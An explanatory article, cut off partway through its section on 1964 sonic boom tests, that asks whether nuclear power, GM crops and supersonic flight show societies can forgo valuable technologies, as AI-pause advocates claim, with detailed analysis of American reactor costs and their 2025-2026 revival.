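# Economically valuable technologies curtailed by regulation and public opposition

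## The claim that societies already give up profitable technologies

Some technologies work and promise large profits or savings but are little used because regulators restrict them or much of the public opposes them. The usual examples are nuclear power, genetically modified crops in Europe and supersonic flight over land. Since 2022, advocates of an artificial intelligence (AI) pause, a temporary or indefinite stop to the development of more capable general AI, have cited these cases as evidence that a society can turn down a lucrative technology it thinks is dangerous.

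PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* says that drawing a red line around what people may develop is "something we do all the time". Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, had already guessed that the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought".

The claim that societies already give up profitable technologies is a response to a widespread belief that a technology with large economic rewards will be built whatever anyone wants. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) state that belief without much hedging in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, and a ban to a barrier that delays the water but never stops it reaching the valley floor. The three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, so they have a stake in the conclusion. They accept that governments can delay or regulate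 a technology, and they call a technology inevitable only if it brings quick and overwhelming advantages. One clear counterexample would disprove the simplest form of the belief, but a counterexample to this narrower version must also involve a large gain and a lasting restriction.

The three cases differ widely. Nuclear power stations generate electricity from the heat released by splitting heavy atoms, and the industry has had several waves of optimism since the 1950s. According to Pendleton, Levite and Dalton, in *New Nuclear Responsibility*, delays, cost overruns and worries about safety and waste repeatedly dashed those hopes in the United States, while some other countries closed working reactors by political decision. Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have inserted or altered, for instance to make a plant resist insects. Farmers grow them widely in the Americas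 but hardly at all in the European Union. Supersonic aircraft fly faster than sound and trail a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, after people complained about the noise in surveys.

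### Restraint, friction and weak economics

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calls the pattern that pause advocates have in mind a "resisted temptation". Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines this as a situation where some actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but passed it up out of concern for harms that would not directly affect that actor. A technology may therefore be missing from the market for any of three reasons: someone resisted the temptation, nobody was tempted, or something other than such concern got in the way.

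Deliberate restraint is a decision not to develop or use a technology because of its dangers or ethical objections to it, made with some knowledge of what is being given up. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) uses the term more broadly, for any decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment.

Friction consists of costs, delays and procedures that hold back a technology even though nobody intended them to stop it. Maas gives an example from England, where inventors and investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. A more modern source of friction is the regulatory ratchet, in which officials add and tighten safety rules but rarely remove any.

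Weak economics means that the technology would have done poorly in the market even without opposition.

Suppose a new kind of long-life milk powder is still not sold in a country twenty years after chemists invented it. This is deliberate restraint if parliament heard evidence that the powder might harm infants, heard from the dairies how much money it would save, and banned it. It is friction if no one banned the powder, but it needed approval from three agencies, each agency added its own long trial after an unrelated food scandal, and every applicant ran out of money. Or the agencies may have approved the powder within a year, and shoppers ignored it because fresh milk was nearby and tasted better. The powder is missing from shops in all three cases, and there might have been protests outside the ministry in all three, so protests alone don't prove that public opposition kept it off the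 market.

To tell the versions apart, a historian has to know what people intended, which is poorly recorded. Maas thinks the usual mistake is to assume that a project was never viable when a state in fact dropped it because of its risks. Advocates of a pause can make the opposite mistake, treating a commercial failure as an act of restraint because there were also protests. Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the nuclear study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), could not settle the question for the United States. The rules that made American reactors so expensive may have come from a regulator with badly set incentives or from activists who wanted delay, and Heninger says deciding between the two would take research into the motives of individual officials.

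Opposition to a technology can also weaken its economics later. Most technologies get cheaper as firms build more of them. Rick Korzekwa, in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, argues that nuclear power did so until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants and with it the chance to learn how to build them cheaply. If Korzekwa is right, the weak economics of reactors today result partly from earlier opposition, and looking only at present costs would understate its effect.

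### What a missing technology costs

Value forgone is the gain a society misses by not using a technology, measured against the next-best alternative it uses instead. A country without reactors still has electricity, so its loss is the difference between what people pay for power and what they would have paid with reactors. That difference can be small even if the nuclear industry would have had enormous sales. Heninger estimates that the United States forgoes about $16 billion a year if new reactors would have replaced coal, but almost nothing if they would have replaced natural gas.

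Consider a hypothetical country that bans a type of power plant that would supply 20 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year at $60 each, with no deaths and no carbon emissions. Sales would be $1.2 billion a year, but that figure is almost useless for measuring the loss, which depends on what the country burns instead. In one case, the replacement fuel costs $80 per megawatt-hour and causes 10 deaths and 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions per million megawatt-hours. In the other, it costs $62 and causes 1 death and 200,000 tonnes of emissions. In both cases, each tonne of carbon dioxide does $50 of damage, and the builder of the banned plants would have kept a quarter of the direct saving as profit.

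| Missed each year | If the country burns the dirty fuel | If it burns the cleaner fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Direct saving | 20 million × $20 = $400 million | 20 million × $2 = $40 million |
| Deaths avoided | 200 | 20 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10 million tonnes × $50 = $500 million | 4 million tonnes × $50 = $200 million |
| Builder's profit | $100 million | $10 million |

Health and climate effects get their own rows because they do not appear on anyone's electricity bill, and because pricing them requires contested judgements about what a life or a tonne of carbon is worth. People who disagree about those values can still agree on the direct saving. The separation also prevents a common exaggeration. For the cleaner fuel, an analyst who added up the money rows for society would report a loss of $240 million a year, compared with $10 million for the firm that might have built the plants.

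The least certain number in such a calculation is what the technology would have cost without the restriction, since nobody has observed that situation. Heninger assumes that American builders could have matched South Korean construction costs, which are about a quarter of the American level. In the invented country, if the forbidden plants turned out to cost $75 per megawatt-hour instead of $60, the direct saving over the dirty fuel would fall from $400 million to $100 million. Korzekwa's point about learning implies that the saving could also be larger, because a technology that firms had kept building might by now be cheaper than any current estimate.

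### Who would have gained

How tempting a technology is depends on value capture, the share of its gain that goes to those who decide whether to build it. In the hypothetical country with the dirty fuel, that share is a quarter of the direct saving, or a ninth of the monetary gain once climate damage is included. A firm that gives up $100 million has resisted a temptation of that size, even if society lost $900 million.

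Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the AI Impacts cases show strong resistance to temptation. Besides nuclear power, the group had studied geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere) and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The value at stake ranged from hundreds of billions of dollars into the trillions, but Korzekwa could not say whether the actual temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. Having Covid vaccines two months earlier would have saved many lives, but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more, because demand was not changing that quickly.

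Officials have even more lopsided incentives. Regulators take the blame when something they approve goes wrong, get little credit when it goes well, and are rarely held to account for a good product that never appeared. A regulator may therefore face no consequences for a refusal that costs society billions. This helps explain how restrictions survive, and it makes them weaker evidence about what happens when the people in charge expect to gain wealth or power from going ahead. Korzekwa expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering.

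### Five questions

The five questions below test the claim in the same way for every case. The first three come from AI Impacts' definition. The other two are based on the predictions of people who believe such technologies are inevitable. They expect that rivals will go ahead with a technology and that a ban will only delay it.

1. Did someone decide to stop the technology because of its dangers, knowing roughly the cost? A referendum or a cabinet decision after a public argument about prices is good evidence. A slow build-up of technical rules is poor evidence, even if the result is the same.
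2. How large was the value forgone? Only the gap to the next-best alternative counts, which is why a technology with a good substitute (another technology that does roughly the same job at roughly the same cost) is easy to give up.
3. Who would have captured the value, and did they fight for it? An industry that stood to make a fortune, lobbied hard and lost is a far better precedent than one that quietly lost interest.
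4. Did other countries go ahead, and did the abstainer fall behind? France embraced nuclear power and Italy gave it up, so refusal by one country plainly does not need agreement from all. But Barnett and colleagues predict that a nation which declines advanced AI will soon fall far behind the rest of the world, and an abstainer that lost only a little money cannot tell anyone whether a government would accept that.
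5. Did the restriction hold when the gain grew or the objection weakened? These are separate tests. A rule that gives way because the profits have become too tempting has failed as restraint. A rule that its makers lift because the danger has gone has done its job.

All three cases came under pressure in 2026. AI data centres' demand for electricity is contributing to new enthusiasm for nuclear power in the United States (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), a clear instance of a growing gain. On 17 June the European Parliament adopted easier rules for some plants bred with newer genetic techniques, according to its *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). At the end of June the FAA (2026) proposed replacing the ban on overland supersonic flight with a noise limit. The U.S. Department of Transportation's reasons mix the two tests, citing both flight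 techniques that keep the boom from reaching the ground and increased interest in supersonic flight.

Even a case that does well on every question cannot show how common such cases are. AI Impacts found its examples by brainstorming, asking around and searching for them, so the collection can show that resistance happens but not how often. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, from AI Impacts, lists GM crops only as a plausible case that the group had not investigated. Maas suspects that ordinary historical memory is biased the other way, because the weapons that states built are well remembered and those they abandoned at the design stage are mostly forgotten. Nobody has a count that would correct for both biases.

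### Choice and accident as precedents for AI

If a country rejected a technology because it judged the dangers greater than the gains, a government that came to fear advanced AI might do the same. A country that lost an industry to accumulated procedure shows that a valuable field can stall, but not that anyone could stall one on purpose, or stop dangerous research while sparing the useful kind. A technology abandoned because it was a bad investment is not evidence either way.

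Some people still defend unintended curtailments as precedents. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would not start and finish another reactor before 2023. The listener might expect a nuclear war or a police state, but in fact ever-tightening regulation made reactors uneconomic while the rest of the economy kept growing. Heninger thinks AI could stall in the same undramatic way. He concedes in a note that the example is slightly too neat, because the dates belong to different plants. It is still a fair answer to people who say that only a world government could halt a technology, though a much weaker one to people who doubt that anyone can halt one deliberately. Heninger also writes that the bans that work result from a concerted effort.

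How much this matters depends on what the advocates want. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, expects superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, to be lethal. In its *Summary* (2026), MIRI calls for humanity to build an "off switch" for AI development and then probably use it for a long-term halt. Someone would have to choose such a halt, most countries able to develop such AI would have to join it, and it would have to last even as the rewards for breaking it grew. Korzekwa adds a difficulty that older technologies did not pose. Two nuclear plants produce about twice the waste of one, so a restriction that stops most plants removes most of the harm, whereas a single sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger everyone.

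## Nuclear construction in the United States since 1954

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors in the United States. It also gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear technology, the job of building a viable industry. The AEC began by subsidising small prototypes. By the early 1970s utilities were ordering dozens of full-sized reactors, and within a few years they were cancelling them. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* called this a "rags-to-riches-to-rags story", even though the study's cost data end in 1976.

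Utilities stopped ordering new reactors mainly because they had become too expensive, although neither Congress nor any president banned them. Whether regulation and public opposition curtailed nuclear construction in the United States therefore depends on why reactors became so expensive.

### From prototypes to cancellations

The early commercial plants were built quickly. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that those finished in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months. The American Nuclear Society reviewed the Atomic Energy Commission's annual reports on the industry and found no mention of delays or cost overruns in those for 1964 to 1968.

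Protest against nuclear power is about as old as the industry. In the early 1960s, local opponents stopped a plant planned for Bodega Bay, near San Francisco. Groups such as Friends of the Earth and the Union of Concerned Scientists grew out of local campaigns like this one, but AI Impacts notes that they never defeated nuclear power directly in national politics.

Costs were already rising by the end of the 1960s. In its report for 1969, the AEC attributed part of the increase to pressures that were not unique to nuclear power (Davis 2018, *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 2*). According to ANS's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3*, the prices of equipment, materials and construction labour were all rising quickly around 1970. The AEC also had to license more plants each year, and designs kept changing because several manufacturers were competing for the same customers.

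In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the AEC was not properly applying a new environmental law to its reactor licences. The AEC had to rewrite its procedures. Pielke reports that the decision affected 88 reactors then between permit and operating licence, and that the revised rules required changes to existing designs. Congress later split up the AEC, and in 1975 its regulatory work passed to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

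Orders peaked in 1973 and then collapsed. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) point out in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that 40% of all American cancellations came before the accident, although popular accounts often date the industry's decline from it. The accident made matters much worse for the plants then under construction. Pielke, citing a study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, says that their median construction time was 2.2 times that of earlier plants and their median cost, excluding interest, was 2.8 times as high.

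Utilities began only two more projects in the following decades, each with two reactors. The owners of VC Summer in South Carolina abandoned theirs in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The owners of Vogtle in Georgia completed theirs for about $35 billion, against a first estimate of $14 billion. Pielke lists four causes that the Department of Energy gave for Vogtle's overruns: components that failed tests 40% to 80% of the time and needed rework, factory-made modules that arrived late and incomplete, too little engineering before work started, and a workforce with no experience after a thirty-year gap. The second new Vogtle reactor cost less than the first, which suggests that the builders learned from experience.

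### Two ways to state the cost

Economists usually compare reactors by overnight construction cost, which is what a plant would cost per kilowatt of capacity if it were built overnight, with no interest during construction. By this measure, Vogtle cost about $7,730 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. The measure is useful for comparing designs, but it also leaves out fuel and the hours a plant stands idle.

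The levelized cost of electricity includes all of these. An analyst adds up everything the plant will cost over its life, divides by all the electricity it will produce, and discounts both so that distant years count for less:

levelized cost = (sum of discounted yearly costs) ÷ (sum of discounted yearly output)

The result is the average price per megawatt-hour at which the plant would break even. Construction accounts for about 80% of that price for a reactor, which burns very little fuel, and the owner spends most of the construction money years before the plant earns any revenue.

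Delay is therefore expensive even when it adds no concrete. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $4 billion, which the owner borrows in equal instalments at the end of each year of construction. The debt on opening day would be:

| | Interest at 5% | Interest at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Built in 5 years | $4.4 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Built in 10 years | $5.0 billion | $6.4 billion |

Interest ranges from about $0.4 billion in the best of the four cases to $2.4 billion in the worst, while the overnight cost is the same in all of them. On average, interest makes up 46% of the upfront cost of an American reactor. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues cite this figure in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, taking it from the study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus.

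### How safety rules raised the bill

A new safety requirement costs far less to meet while a plant is being designed than after construction has begun, and American regulators often applied new requirements to half-built plants. Pielke, drawing on a 1981 study by Charles Komanoff, reports that the number of official guides to acceptable design and construction practice rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and that builders sometimes had to tear out and redo finished work. The count somewhat overstates the burden, since a guide may only describe a way to meet an existing rule, but a utility in 1973 still could not know what rules its plant would have to satisfy in 1980.

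Many of the rules had a good reason. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through a room of cables, and the NRC then tightened fire protection nationwide. The Cato Institute, a think tank generally hostile to regulation, cites the fire as some justification for the stricter standards, and says that nobody knows whether the rules as a whole are worth their cost. A regulatory ratchet can work this way even when everyone involved is reasonable, because each accident or near miss produces a rule that is easy to defend, and no comparable event prompts officials to remove one.

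Builders also changed how they worked. The last edition of a Department of Energy cost database, from 1988, describes designers reacting to a rapid stream of new codes, managers preoccupied with inspections, and extremely precise analyses, all of which left workers with low morale. From the late 1970s the NRC stationed its own inspectors at construction sites.

Federal rules set a maximum radiation dose and also require operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), taking cost into account. Critics such as Jack Devanney, whose cost estimates AI Impacts also uses, argue that this requirement has no natural stopping point. If nuclear power became much cheaper than coal, an official could reasonably ask the industry to spend part of the difference on more shielding, so any saving would tend to be spent on further protection. The argument is plausible but hard to quantify.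 Much of the rework of the 1970s concerned fires, cooling water and quality checks, which have little to do with routine doses.

All these changes lengthened construction. Plants of the late 1970s routinely took 150 to 200 months to build, and several took more than 250, so their owners paid interest three or four times as long as owners of the early plants had.

### Slow demand, dear money, bad management and cheap gas

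Utilities had planned their reactors expecting electricity use to grow by about 7% a year. After the 1973 oil shock it grew far more slowly, and many of the plants on order were no longer needed. This explains many of the cancellations before Three Mile Island without reference to safety. It also makes the figures on delay harder to interpret, because a utility that did not yet need the power had a reason to slow construction.

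Interest rates were also very high from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, when the slowest plants were under construction. High rates hurt any project that spends heavily for a decade before earning anything, so they hurt reactors more than gas plants, which are quick and cheap to build. Rules and interest rates multiplied each other's effect, as in the table above, so there is no clean way to divide the extra interest between them.

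Poor management caused some of the trouble. In a survey of workers at six plants, missing materials and tools accounted for 27% of unproductive time. American utilities also bought from four competing manufacturers and then asked for changes, which left little chance to repeat a design. A former NRC project manager, commenting on Pielke's article, recalls that utilities could not agree on what red and green indicator lights should mean. The same commenter says the owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island had to build a new building for emergency generators after it emerged that the original supplier had ignored its quality requirements.

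Even in the worst years, an American company could sometimes build a reactor fairly cheaply. Florida's St. Lucie-2 took only six years and cost $3,100 per kilowatt, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. One plant is limited evidence, but its builders worked under the same federal regulator as everyone else.

Cheap natural gas came too late to explain why reactor orders stopped in the 1970s, but it explains much of why they did not resume. Between 2010 and 2022 the share of American electricity generated from gas rose from 24% to 40%. By then low gas prices were threatening even reactors that had long ago recovered their construction costs.

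### What the cost studies found

In the most ambitious comparison, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built, because earlier studies had looked mostly at the United States and France in the 1970s and 1980s. The United States was an outlier. Costs rose more slowly in most of the other countries and fell in South Korea. Lovering et al. concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to get more expensive. Nordhaus goes further in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, saying that costs escalated dramatically only in the United States, after Three Mile Island. Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for nuclear power.

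Two groups of critics replied in the same journal. Koomey and colleagues object that overnight cost leaves out the years of borrowing that make reactors risky. They say that the French figures omit €10 billion of engineering and labour, and that the Korean figures come from the country's own nuclear utility and no independent auditor has checked them. The paper's argument depends mostly on Korea, the only one of the seven countries where costs clearly fell in the modern era. Gilbert and colleagues add that the paper gives the number of Korean reactors as 24, 25, 26 and 28 in different places. In their own sample of 180 reactors in seven countries, construction went over budget by 117% on average, compared with 71% for dams, 13% for gas and coal plants and 1% for solar farms.

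The critics are right about interest, but their point also supports the other side. If delay is a large part of a reactor's cost, regulators who caused delay did more damage than the overnight cost shows. The Korean data are a more serious weakness. Without them, there is little evidence that a country can keep making reactors cheaper, although France and Japan still show that costs need not rise as they did in America. Pielke puts the cost of Japan's reactors from the 1980s onward at $2,200 to $5,700 per kilowatt, higher than before but without a continuous rise.

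Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, used the same data to ask what would have happened if the early progress had continued. Lang found that American overnight costs initially fell by 23% each time total capacity doubled, a learning rate of 23%. This lasted until construction had started on about 32 gigawatts worldwide, in the late 1960s. After that, costs rose by 94% per doubling. The increase began before the Calvert Cliffs ruling and well before Three Mile Island.

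World nuclear capacity doubled almost four more times by 2015. Lang calculates that at the old learning rate, an American reactor would then have cost $349 per kilowatt instead of the actual $3,881. If the world had also kept adding 30 gigawatts a year after 1985, nuclear power could have replaced 69,000 terawatt-hours of coal generation and prevented 4.2 million deaths from pollution and other causes. With faster growth, it could have prevented 9.5 million deaths.

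These numbers are too optimistic to use as a measure of value forgone. For comparison, a gas plant, which has no containment building, costs about $1,200 per kilowatt. Koomey and colleagues doubt that the early costs mean much, because the first reactors were small demonstration units and the next were "turnkey" plants that manufacturers sold at fixed prices. Falling prices in those years may reflect what utilities paid much more than what the plants cost to build. Lang's estimate of 4.2 million deaths also assumes 60 deaths per terawatt-hour of coal power. With AI Impacts' figure of 25, it would be about 1.7 million. Lang does not study the causes of the reversal, but thinks the likely root was growing fear about safety, heightened by the protest movement, and the political response to it.

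*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the best attempt to separate the causes. It begins with 107 American plants and finds that cost more than doubled with each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity. Mixing different designs together does not explain the increase, because cost also rose within each of the four most common designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

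They then split the cost of one standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase. Pielke attributes much of that to changing rules. That may be right, but the figure includes indirect spending whatever its cause, and a builder could have hired an extra supervisor because of a new regulation or because the site was badly run.

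Eash-Gates and colleagues studied why one component became more expensive: the steel and concrete containment building that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They modelled the cost from design drawings, wages, material prices and the speed at which crews laid steel and concrete, and assigned each change to a probable cause. About 30% of the increase came from safety staff and procedures interfering directly with the work. Research and design changes accounted for roughly another 30%, mostly because a newer reactor with passive cooling needed a much thicker steel shell. Most of the rest came from crews getting slower for other reasons. Between 1976 and 1987, the concrete that nuclear workers placed per hour fell by half.

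The 30% figure is the closest thing to a measurement of safety regulation's share, but people on both sides can misuse it. It covers only the building, which accounts for 3% to 4% of a plant's direct and indirect costs. It also leaves out rules that worked indirectly, by shaping the new design or lowering morale. The share for the whole plant is probably well above 30%, but these data do not support the claim that regulation explains nearly everything.

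### The $16 billion estimate, step by step

To estimate the value forgone, Heninger starts with a market of about 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity a year. Heninger assumes that reactors could have supplied another 20% of this, or 800 million megawatt-hours, because coal, gas and wind have each gained or lost roughly that much market share without the grid being rebuilt.

To estimate the saving per megawatt-hour, Heninger takes $150 as a typical levelized cost for a new American reactor. Construction accounts for 80% of this, or $120, and everything else for $30. South Korean construction costs are about a quarter of American ones, which would cut the $120 to $30 and the total to $60. Heninger judges that such a reactor would be about $20 cheaper than coal, which has a published range of $70 to $160, and would cost about the same as gas, which ranges from $40 to $70.

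800 million megawatt-hours × $20 = $16 billion a year

The same multiplication gives a saving of roughly zero over gas. Americans spend about $400 billion a year on electricity, so the saving over coal would be about 4% of that.

The result depends heavily on the comparison with Korea. If American builders had only halved their construction costs, the total cost would be $90 per megawatt-hour, $10 more than the price Heninger implicitly uses for coal, and the saving would become a loss of $8 billion a year. Builders would have had to cut construction costs by nearly 60% to break even with coal. Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that independently verified cost data from Korea, Japan and China are largely missing.

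The assumption that new reactors would replace coal is also generous for recent years. Coal's share of American electricity fell from 45% in 2010 to 20% in 2022, so new reactors could have saved $16 billion in 2022 only by replacing every coal plant still running. Reactors built in the 1980s would have replaced far more coal, and the loss over the following decades may have been larger than any figure for a recent year.

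The indirect effects are bigger and less sensitive to construction costs. Heninger multiplies the same 800 million megawatt-hours by published rates of deaths and emissions, and prices carbon dioxide at $51 a tonne:

| For 20% of US electricity | Nuclear | Gas | Coal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per terawatt-hour | 0.03 | 3 | 25 |
| Deaths per year | about 20 | about 2,000 | about 20,000 |
| Tonnes of carbon dioxide per gigawatt-hour | 3 | 500 | 800 |
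| Climate damage per year | $0.1 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion |

Most of the nuclear deaths in this table come from the evacuation around Fukushima in Japan, and Heninger is not sure they should be counted. Even compared with gas, nuclear power would save the United States about 2,000 lives and $20 billion of climate damage a year, and would add almost nothing to its electricity bills. The companies that decided whether to build bore hardly any of the loss from not building.

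### The revival of 2025 and 2026

After nuclear construction stalled, nobody powerful had a pressing reason to revive it until technology companies began looking for large, steady supplies of electricity for AI data centres. These companies can sign fixed-price contracts lasting decades, which removes the risk that demand will disappear before a plant opens, as it did in the 1970s.

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One of them, Executive Order 14300, is the most direct attempt by any president to reverse the steady tightening of nuclear regulation. It requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its reliance on the principle that radiation exposure should be kept "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA).

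The NRC has changed its rules more slowly than the order might suggest. In July 2026 it published a 553-page proposal on reactor licensing, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, thinks may be the most consequential in a generation. In September gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, described a broad overhaul, also still a proposal, that would cover existing plants as well as new applicants. The NRC finalised its first major change to reactor rules under the order on 22 October, seventeen months after the signing, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). This modest change lets companies support their applications with test data from reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War, but they must still show that the commercial plant meets every NRC requirement.

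In November the agency also limited the work of its independent committee of safety experts to new designs and other significant issues, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports. This removes a procedural step without lowering a safety standard, though critics of the order might say it removes a check on the standards.

Larson (2026), in *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate*, counts three closed plants that their owners are bringing back, all at very different stages. Palisades in Michigan is the furthest along. Its former owner shut it in May 2022, nine years before its licence was due to expire, and sold it to Holtec, which planned to dismantle it but soon decided to restart it. Carmody and Smith (2026), in *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away*, report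 that Energy Secretary Chris Wright told reporters in late October 2026 that the plant might be running by the end of November.

On 30 November the Palisades reactor had all its fuel but was still in cold shutdown, with its coolant below 93°C and no chain reaction, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). Loading had stopped in September when a fuel assembly tipped over, and engineers had to design and build a machine to retrieve it. Combs (2026) reports in *Damaged nuclear fuel assembly retrieved but criticism of Palisades restart plan escalates* that the regulator had also warned Holtec about a "chilled work environment", the industry's term for a workplace where staff are afraid to raise safety concerns.

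Technology companies have so far signed more contracts for nuclear power than there are new reactors. Some contracts cover plants that were already running, such as Meta's June 2025 agreement to support the Clinton plant in Illinois. Others pay for restarts. Microsoft agreed in September 2024 to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, and Google made a similar agreement for Duane Arnold in Iowa in October 2025. A third group covers reactors that had not yet been built, including up to 500 megawatts that Google agreed in 2024 to buy from Kairos Power, a developer of small reactors. Construction has begun on at least one new plant, in Wyoming, where TerraPower, which Bill Gates co-founded, broke ground on the non-nuclear part in June 2024.

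Restarts are weak evidence that the country can build reactors again. Running an existing plant costs about $29 per megawatt-hour, according to figures that AI Impacts quotes, while electricity from a new one costs $129 to $198. A company can therefore profit from restarting an old reactor even if every cause of the original cost increase remains.

### The five questions for American reactors

State and local opponents deliberately stopped nuclear projects in particular places, but nobody made a national decision to stop nuclear power knowing what it would cost. Local protesters defeated Bodega Bay, and in 1976 California barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of the waste. At Shoreham, according to the former NRC project manager, the county and Governor Mario Cuomo refused to take part in evacuation planning, partly to win votes. The finished plant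 never ran above 5% of its power. Most of the national stall was procedural friction, on top of weak demand and high interest rates, though Heninger could not rule out that activists had added some of the procedure as a deliberate strategy.

The savings forgone on electricity bills are somewhere between almost nothing and $16 billion a year, and the losses in health and climate are larger. Little of the savings would have gone to the people running the utilities, because state commissions set most utilities' prices according to their costs, and customers would have received much of any saving. The utilities hardly acted as if their opponents had cost them a fortune. They cancelled many of the plants themselves, and some were relieved to be out of them.

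Other countries expanded nuclear power. France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors, and China's nuclear output has grown by almost 800% in two decades. According to Pielke, recent Chinese plants cost about $1,300 per kilowatt, a sixth of Vogtle's cost. The United States fell behind in building reactors but not noticeably in wealth or power, since it had plenty of coal and gas. Critics of the nuclear precedent have since made this point.

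The stall in nuclear construction lasted more than forty years, although no law required it. Serious efforts to end it began when new reactors became more valuable, and the presidential order to loosen the rules followed within a few years of the boom in data centres. This suggests that similar obstacles may not hold back a much more valuable technology. The stall has not ended completely, partly because rules are no longer the only obstacle. The country lost its experienced builders and suppliers while it was not building, and the NRC cannot restore them by changing a regulation.

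## Supersonic flight over land since 1964

Supersonic flight over land was restricted by law, whereas American utilities stopped ordering reactors without being legally required to. Since 1973 a federal regulation, now 14 CFR 91.817, has forbidden civil aircraft to fly faster than sound over the United States without special permission. Officials plainly stopped these flights because of the noise, but it is much less clear that the ban cost anyone a lot of money. The Anglo-French Concorde, the only supersonic airliner that stayed in service for long, did poorly even over the oceans, where the ban did not apply.

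### Sonic booms and overpressure

A moving aircraft creates pressure disturbances that spread at the speed of sound, about 760 miles per hour near the ground and 660 in the cold air at cruising height. An aircraft's Mach number is its speed divided by the speed of sound in the air around it. Above Mach 1, the aircraft outruns its own sound, and the pressure changes from its nose, wings and tail build up into shock waves. These merge into two on the way down, one at the front and one at the back, according to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). People on the ground hear a crack like thunder, or two in quick succession.

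An aircraft trails shock waves for as long as it stays supersonic, so everyone along the route hears the boom, not only those near where the aircraft first passed Mach 1. From 50,000 feet, the boom covers a strip about 50 miles wide.

Overpressure is the amount by which a shock wave raises the air pressure above normal, measured in the United States in pounds per square foot (psf). Normal pressure at sea level is about 2,116 psf, and Concorde's boom added just under 2 psf, less than a thousandth. People riding a lift down 25 feet experience the same increase without noticing. The boom is startling because the pressure jumps within a few thousandths of a second. Its loudness therefore depends on the speed of the rise as well as its size, and overpressure measures only the size.

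### Oklahoma City, 1964

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would build a supersonic transport (SST). No manufacturer could afford to develop one alone, so the government promised to pay most of the cost. The FAA then needed to know how much noise from sonic booms the public would tolerate.

The FAA chose to run its sonic boom tests in Oklahoma City, which had a large air force base nearby and where one in four jobs was in aircraft manufacturing, according to Slate's *Oklahoma City sonic boom tests terrified residents in 1964* (2014). The agency did not ask the city council or any other elected body for permission. Jalopnik's *Why The Air Force Bombarded Oklahoma City With Sonic Booms* adds that the Chamber of Commerce, which hoped the city would become a centre for supersonic transport, used its influence to keep the council from telling the FAA to stop.

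From February to July 1964, military jets produced eight sonic booms a day, 1,253 in all, over the Oklahoma City area, where about 750,000 people lived. For *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965), researchers interviewed almost 3,000 adults three times each. The interviewers presented the study as a general survey about life in the area and waited for people to bring up the booms.

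| | First 11 weeks | Next 8 weeks | Last 7 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overpressure under the flight path | 1.13 psf | 1.23 psf | 1.60 psf |
| More than a little annoyed | 37% | 44% | 56% |
| Felt like complaining | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| Could learn to live with eight booms a day | over 90% | 81% | 73% |

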